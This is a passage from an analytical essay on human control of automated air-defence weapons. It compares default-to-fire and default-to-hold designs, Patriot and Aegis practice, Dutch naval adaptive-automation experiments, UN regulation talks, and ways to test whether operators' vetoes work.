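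Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) describes the weapons at issue as those that can select and engage targets "without human intervention in those functions". Management by exception seems to fit this description, since the weapon can do both if nobody acts. But a government could argue that a supervisor with a veto takes part in those functions even when she stays silent. The US directive rules out this reading by classifying supervised weapons as autonomous. A treaty without a similar clause could leave room for that argument. Outlook India also notes that "in the loop" and "on the loop" are not agreed legal categories.

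It can be just as unclear what a person has selected. In July 2026 a Russian drone killed three civilians at a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia. Outlook India, citing an investigation by The New York Times, reports that operators apparently directed the drone to the station and its software then picked out what were probably propane tanks. On that account, a person chose the target if it was the station, but the software chose it if it was the tanks. Russia has not confirmed how the drone worked.

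Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that the International Committee of the Red Cross wants to ban unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that target people directly, and to restrict the rest. Under those rules, a missile battery in automatic mode could be classified as autonomous and still be lawful, with limits on its use. The coalition Stop Killer Robots would also prohibit weapons that humans cannot meaningfully control. Under that test, a state would have to show that its operators could actually use their veto.

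The conference ended on 21 November with an agreement to develop rules within two years, but without a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty. Reuters' *Nations agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* reports that around 100 countries had supported binding rules and that the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them. Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* says that some delegations had objected to the word "negotiate". Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a "significant achievement", but conceded in Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026) that people could see the glass as half full or half empty.

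The expert group will now draft an instrument and recommend its legal form, which could still be a binding protocol. The group may have to decide whether an unused veto counts as human intervention. The convention works by consensus among its 128 parties, so any state that depends on automatic air defence can block an answer that would restrict it.

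## Designs that keep a person's decision effective

A state that wants to count an unused veto as human control would have to show that the operator could have used it. Several design choices, each aimed at a particular failure, make it more likely that an operator can use a veto. The evidence for them comes mostly from accidents, simulators and other industries, and they all have drawbacks.

### Separate defaults for different targets

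A single default works badly when a system identifies some kinds of target much more reliably than others. In the earlier example of 1,000 proposals, 20 targets were invalid. Suppose the system labels 900 targets as ballistic missiles, 2 of them wrongly, and 100 as hostile aircraft, 18 of them wrongly. The break-even point is 449 for the supposed missiles and about 4.6 for the supposed aircraft.

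A commander who considers a wrongful shot 100 times as bad as a missed threat should therefore use management by exception for missiles and management by consent for aircraft. The table covers only the 40 per cent of proposals that the operator doesn't answer in time.

| Default | Wrongful shots | Missed threats | Total harm, in missed threats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consent for everything | 0 | 392 | 392 |
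| Exception for everything | 8 | 0 | 800 |
| Exception for missiles, consent for aircraft | 0.8 | 33 | 113 |

This design is weak because the default depends on the label. In Hawley's account of the F/A-18 shootdown, the batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, and the system had labelled the false track as a ballistic missile. A designer could instead tie the default to measurements, such as a combination of speed and height that no aircraft can reach. Slower or lower missiles would then need approval, and a false track might still show a speed that high.

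Mixed defaults also give the crew more to remember. Ruff and Calhoun found that people did better when linked tasks had similar levels of automation, so the console would need to show which default applies to each track.

### Limits on area, time and number

Permission to fire automatically can outlast the reason for it. A crew may switch a battery to automatic during a missile attack and leave it in that mode when friendly aircraft start to return. To prevent this, designers could make the permission cover only one part of the airspace, expire after 30 minutes, or allow only two shots before the weapon has to wait for approval.

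Aegis already has some limits of this kind. In a 2024 study of automation bias, Kahn and colleagues describe settings that limit Aegis to sending IFF queries within a chosen area, or to firing at threats that meet set parameters. *Meaningful Human Command* (2026) proposes a broader version for military robots, in which a commander delegates control within "certified and bounded behaviour and performance envelopes". It illustrates the idea with a story about an uncrewed ground vehicle but does not test it.

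A limit on the number of shots is most useful against repeated errors, since whatever caused one false track may soon cause another. In a real salvo, though, every missile beyond the limit is much more likely to get through, because with the model's original numbers a weapon engages 94 per cent of real threats under management by exception and 54 per cent under management by consent. A time limit could also expire in the middle of an attack, when the crew is least able to notice that the default has changed.

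### Showing the time left and what silence will do

A display could help prevent the mode confusion that Hawley describes in the F/A-18 case by stating the default in words beside the countdown, such as "Fires in 12 seconds unless held" or "Will not fire unless approved". The display would have to appear wherever people give orders that affect firing, including the battalion's command post.

A display can also show the time left as distance. De Greef and Arciszewski point out in *Triggering Adaptive Automation in Naval Command and Control* that a ship's deadlines usually correspond to ranges. A crew must identify a track before it comes within a certain distance, and each weapon has a minimum range inside which it no longer works. Rings on the map could show an operator several of these deadlines at once.

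A clear warning may still have little effect. Kahn and colleagues describe the first fatal US crash involving Tesla's Autopilot, in 2016. The driver had ignored several alerts to keep his hands on the wheel. In December 2023 Tesla recalled two million cars for a software update that made the alerts more prominent and suspended the feature for persistently inattentive drivers. Four months later the US road-safety regulator opened a new investigation, which also covered the update.

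A countdown may also hurry an operator who would otherwise keep looking. And it tells her nothing about whether the label is right.

### A separate command to fire

According to Hawley, an order to ready the launchers resulted in a shot on 2 April 2003. Requiring a separate command to fire at a specific track prevents this, because no other order can then authorise a shot. The Army's later Weapon Safe feature works on this principle.

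Operators can start taking the extra step without thinking if they repeat it often enough. The Military Times opinion article *The military's fabled human in the loop for AI is dangerously misleading* (2026) describes a radiotherapy machine that often stopped with unexplained errors until its operator pressed P to proceed. Operators got used to restarting it dozens or hundreds of times a day. During a real malfunction, one operator kept restarting it and unknowingly gave a patient several overdoses. If 98 per cent of a weapon's proposals are sound, its operators will also learn that approving them is nearly always right.

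Requiring an explicit command to fire also doesn't help if the crew believes a wrong label. According to Kahn and colleagues, Patriot was in semi-automatic mode in some of the 2003 incidents, and a person confirmed the engagement of a misidentified track. They don't say which incidents these were. If they are right, the Tornado incident is more likely to be one of them, since Hawley says the batteries in the F/A-18 incident were in automatic mode.

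One remedy is to have the operator identify the target before she sees the computer's label. She then has her own view to compare with the label, but she has to do more work on every track.

### An abort after launch

The ability to abort a missile in flight gives the operator more time without delaying the shot. Hawley writes that Patriot operators can do this. An abort requires a working link to the missile. Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* describes a radio link that sends Patriot missiles updated sensor readings and can change their course before the missile's own radar tracks the target on the final approach.

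The gain is largest when the veto window is short. In the earlier case of a target flying at 2,000 metres a second, the operator had about 4 seconds to veto the shot. The launch delay and the interceptor's flight take another 11 seconds. If an abort needs 2 seconds to take effect, she has about 13 seconds in all to decide. With a median decision time of 8 seconds, she would decide in time in 79 per cent of cases instead of 12 per cent.

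That estimate assumes the operator keeps questioning the target after launch. A crew trained to trust the system may not do so, and nobody stopped the missiles that hit the F/A-18.

A mistaken abort is hard to undo. The slower target flew at 1,000 metres a second, and the interceptor had to meet it 10 kilometres out. If the operator aborts 5 seconds after the last moment for a useful launch and immediately orders another shot, the second missile meets the target less than 6 kilometres away.

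### A limit on targets per operator

Giving each operator fewer targets keeps reviews from piling up to the point where most are settled by default. De Greef and Arciszewski cite a rule of thumb that people should not be busy more than 70 to 80 per cent of the available time. At the illustrative average of 9.6 seconds per decision used earlier, that allows one new target every 12 to 14 seconds.

Another operator can take the surplus targets, but this requires more staff and someone to divide up the airspace. De Greef and Arciszewski (2007), in *A Closed-Loop Adaptive System for Command and Control*, suggest projecting each track's course to predict how many will enter an operator's sector in the next few minutes. A supervisor could then move some of the work to another operator before the first falls behind. If no other operator is free, the machine has to handle the surplus targets or leave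 them unhandled.

### Adaptive automation in the Dutch navy

Researchers at TNO, a Dutch research institute, designed a system that gives some of this work to the machine when a naval officer is overloaded. *Adaptive Automation in a Naval Combat Management System* (Arciszewski, de Greef and van Delft, 2009) describes the machine as a "virtual team member" that continuously builds its own view of the situation. The software stores the officer's view separately so that it can compare the two for every track.

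| Level | What the machine does | Who does the task |
|---|---|---|
| ADVICE | Shows its view when asked | Officer |
| CONSENT | Points out where its view differs from the officer's | Officer |
| VETO | Does the task and alerts the officer, who can intervene | Machine |
| SYSTEM | Does the task by itself | Machine |

VETO resembles management by exception. In CONSENT, the officer forms a view and the machine then questions it. Despite its name, this is not management by consent, in which the machine prepares an action and waits for approval. It is closer to the remedy for habitual approval.

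The levels apply to particular tasks and objects, so a machine could identify routine airliners while an officer deals with suspicious aircraft. Before an operation, users set upper and lower limits on the level of automation, which Arciszewski and colleagues call working agreements. A navy could, for example, let the machine identify merchant ships at the SYSTEM level but never allow a level above CONSENT for firing.

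#### What makes the level change

The software takes over work when it infers that the officer is overloaded or when a single task is overdue. It infers overload from slow responses, a growing number of differences between its assessments and the officer's, and the number of difficult tracks. A task is overdue if, for example, a hostile missile has come within a set distance and no one has engaged it.

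The overdue-task trigger works like an expired timer, but measures distance instead of time, so it is a case of system-invoked authority. De Greef and Arciszewski intend it as a safety net for an officer who is distracted, has missed a track, or is "postponing a decision with potentially far-reaching consequences". This may be useful for identification, but if the trigger were used for firing, it would override an officer who was holding back because she had doubts about the target.

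Overload is also hard to detect. In their 2007 paper, de Greef and Arciszewski tried to detect it from response time alone, using data from an earlier trial of eight Dutch warfare officers. One officer took 32.9 seconds on average to respond to a signal, and the method would have given the machine more authority whenever a response took longer than 35.9 seconds. In one scenario, that would have happened for 7 of his 21 signals, although his responses in the same scenario had helped to set the threshold. They concluded that response time had to be combined with information about the situation.

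#### The experiments

They then tested whether the tracks on the screen could predict workload. Eighteen students defended a simulated ship with 9, 19 or 34 tracks nearby, of which 1, 7 or 16 behaved in a hostile way. The students rated their workload higher at each step. The total number of tracks and the number of hostile ones rose together, so the results don't show which affected workload more.

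Four warfare officers and four assistants from the Royal Netherlands Navy took part in the main experiment. In scenarios lasting about 20 minutes, they identified ships and aircraft and defended their own ship, with and without adaptive automation. Two scenarios involved conventional warfare. The other two involved smuggling and a possible terrorist attack, and had more tracks that were hard to identify.

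Performance clearly improved with adaptive automation, while the participants' workload ratings and trust stayed about the same. *Adaptive Automation Based on an Object-Oriented Task Model*, a 2010 article apparently on the same experiment, reports an efficiency effect of 60 per cent overall and 65 per cent in the more complicated "asymmetrical" scenarios, with no negative side effects.

This is good evidence that the design helps a busy officer get through the work, but it is weak evidence about wrongful shots. With eight people and such short scenarios, the experiment could easily have missed a rare mistake, such as the machine labelling an airliner hostile.

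In the sessions without adaptive automation, more tracks waited for a first identification during the smuggling scenarios and the participants responded more slowly, but they did not report a higher workload. De Greef and Arciszewski think the participants kept the effort comfortable by concentrating on a smaller area around the ship and accepting more risk elsewhere. One participant admitted that his workload rating should have been five, the maximum, for much of the time. Commanders who set a limit on targets per operator by asking operators how busy they feel may therefore set it too high.

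The officers also left more signals waiting than the assistants did. The researchers attribute this to training, because officers normally handle the difficult tracks and leave the easy ones to an assistant, and they had no assistant here. Software that treats every unanswered signal as a sign of overload would misclassify the ones left waiting out of habit.

Changing the level of automation can itself increase an operator's workload. Rowan (2023), in *Model-Based Assessment of Adaptive Automation's Unintended Consequences*, ran three experiments with 40 people each on a simulation that required several tasks at once. Participants' workload stayed higher for a while after a task switched between manual and automatic control. Automation that takes over a task when an operator is busiest may therefore add to her workload at first.

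### Patriot and Aegis

Crews can also use similar equipment in different ways. Kahn and colleagues, writing for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, compare the Army's Patriot with the Navy's Aegis. Both systems can work under management by consent or management by exception, but the two services adopted different habits.

| | Patriot (Army) | Aegis (Navy) |
|---|---|---|
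| Mode that waits for approval | Semi-automatic | Auto SM |
| Mode that fires unless halted | Automatic | Auto-Special |
| Automatic identification | One mode | Three sets of rules, usable separately or together |
| Usual practice | Automatic mode as the default, in guidance from 2002 | Several qualified sailors help identify a track |
| Emphasis in training | React quickly and trust the system | Equipment can fail, and the crew is responsible |

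Inagaki's account of Aegis conflicts with this table. He wrote that in "automatic special" mode an operator must press the fire button, while Kahn and colleagues say the system fires without any human action. Their account is more recent and compares the modes one by one, so it is probably more reliable.

Aegis crews can identify tracks by hand even when the system is in an autonomous mode, so they can judge a track by more than the computer's label. The Patriot crews of 2003 had little besides the label to judge by. Identifying tracks by hand also requires more trained people.

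The Navy's approach also has a default at the identification stage. A 1991 training manual warned that IFF equipment might be faulty and told crews to get as many aircraft as possible to look at an unidentified contact. But if time was short and no correct reply came, they had to "assume that the contact is an enemy". Under that rule, a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder is treated as hostile by default, before anyone decides whether to fire. A crew that must approve every shot would then be judging a track already labelled an enemy.

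Kahn and colleagues conclude that an organisation's policies can encourage or reduce automation bias, but that neither approach rules out disaster. They contrast Patriot's 2003 shootdowns with the *Vincennes*' shootdown of the airliner in 1988, when the crew did not seem to recognise the correct information from Aegis. One month after their study appeared, the *Gettysburg*, another Aegis cruiser, shot down a friendly jet.

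These cases can't show which service's approach is safer. Comparing them would require knowing how many doubtful tracks each service's crews faced and how many they correctly left alone. The threats also differed, since Patriot batteries in 2003 were mainly waiting for ballistic missiles and the *Vincennes* was fighting Iranian boats when it fired.

### What current programmes say

The clearest recent official statement comes from the Ukrainian defence ministry, which said in June 2026 that an operator orders each engagement by its new interceptor drones. This is management by consent with automatic execution. Another Ukrainian interceptor, Octopus, needs no such approval, according to The Cipher Brief.

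Public descriptions of the established US systems are less precise. ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) lists Phalanx, Aegis and Patriot among weapons that can, under defined conditions, select and engage targets without a person pulling the trigger for each shot. According to Brookings, Patriot's manufacturer, Raytheon, has described it as having "automated operations" with a human "override". Both descriptions fit management by exception, but they concern what the equipment can do. Patriot and Aegis also have modes that wait for approval, so a reader can't tell from either description which default a crew is using in 2026.

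A useful official statement would give the default for each type of target, who may change it, and how long the operator normally has to decide. Governments may not want to publish exact times that an enemy could exploit, but they could still disclose the default.

### Testing whether a veto is real

Evaluators can directly test whether operators can stop a bad shot by inserting invalid targets into exercises and counting how many shots at them the crew stops in time. Even a full description of the default would not show this. Airport security does something similar when it projects images of fake weapons into X-ray scans of passengers' bags.

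For an air-defence crew, the test could work like this:

1. Testers prepare simulated tracks, most of them real threats and a few of them friendly aircraft or false tracks that the system labels hostile.
2. The crew works at its normal console, with the launchers unable to fire, and does not know when an invalid target will appear.
3. The system proposes shots under its usual default and with its usual veto window.
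4. The testers record each answer and whether it came before the last moment at which the shot could be stopped.

They must also count how often the crew wrongly vetoes firing at real threats. Otherwise a crew that vetoed everything would get a perfect score. In the model with the original numbers, the operator under management by exception vetoes firing at 54 per cent of invalid targets and 6 per cent of real threats. The gap of 48 percentage points reflects her judgement, since someone who decided by tossing a coin would veto both at the same rate.

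Some invalid targets should be recognisable from information on the console, and others only by asking another unit. If crews stop the first kind but miss the second, they probably need better communications more than further training. Crews should not be blamed for missing an invalid target that nobody could recognise with the information available, because that miss shows a limit of the system.

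A test needs many inserted invalid targets to measure reliably how often crews stop them. If crews stop 18 out of 20, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 68 to 99 per cent. Even if they stop all 60, they could still be missing almost 5 per cent. But if testers insert invalid targets too often, crews will become more suspicious than they would be in combat, as may have happened to the airline pilots who met a conflict on every descent. If one in every 50 proposals is an invalid target, a test with 60 invalid targets needs 3,000 proposals.

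A busy exercise also can't reproduce a night when nothing happens, so testers could add a single false track to an otherwise quiet watch. About 60 Patriot batteries served in the 2003 war, so one false track at each would have provided about 60 trials without crowding any crew's screen. A crew might dismiss a real missile as a test, so another unit would have to cover the area during the trial.

The same exercises could compare management by consent with management by exception, using similar crews and the same tracks. By the earlier calculation, detecting a rise in wrongful shots from 10 to 20 per cent would take about 200 invalid targets under each arrangement. The drone experiments had far fewer, but an army could reach that number over many routine exercises.

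ARI wants the US military to certify autonomous weapons before awarding a contract, so that the military and Congress have evidence of where a system can be trusted and when it is likely to fail. Results from inserted targets would be suitable evidence if the crews in the test resemble those who will use the weapon. Testers would also have to repeat the test after major changes to the software, the training or the number of operators, because any of these can change how many bad shots a crew stops.
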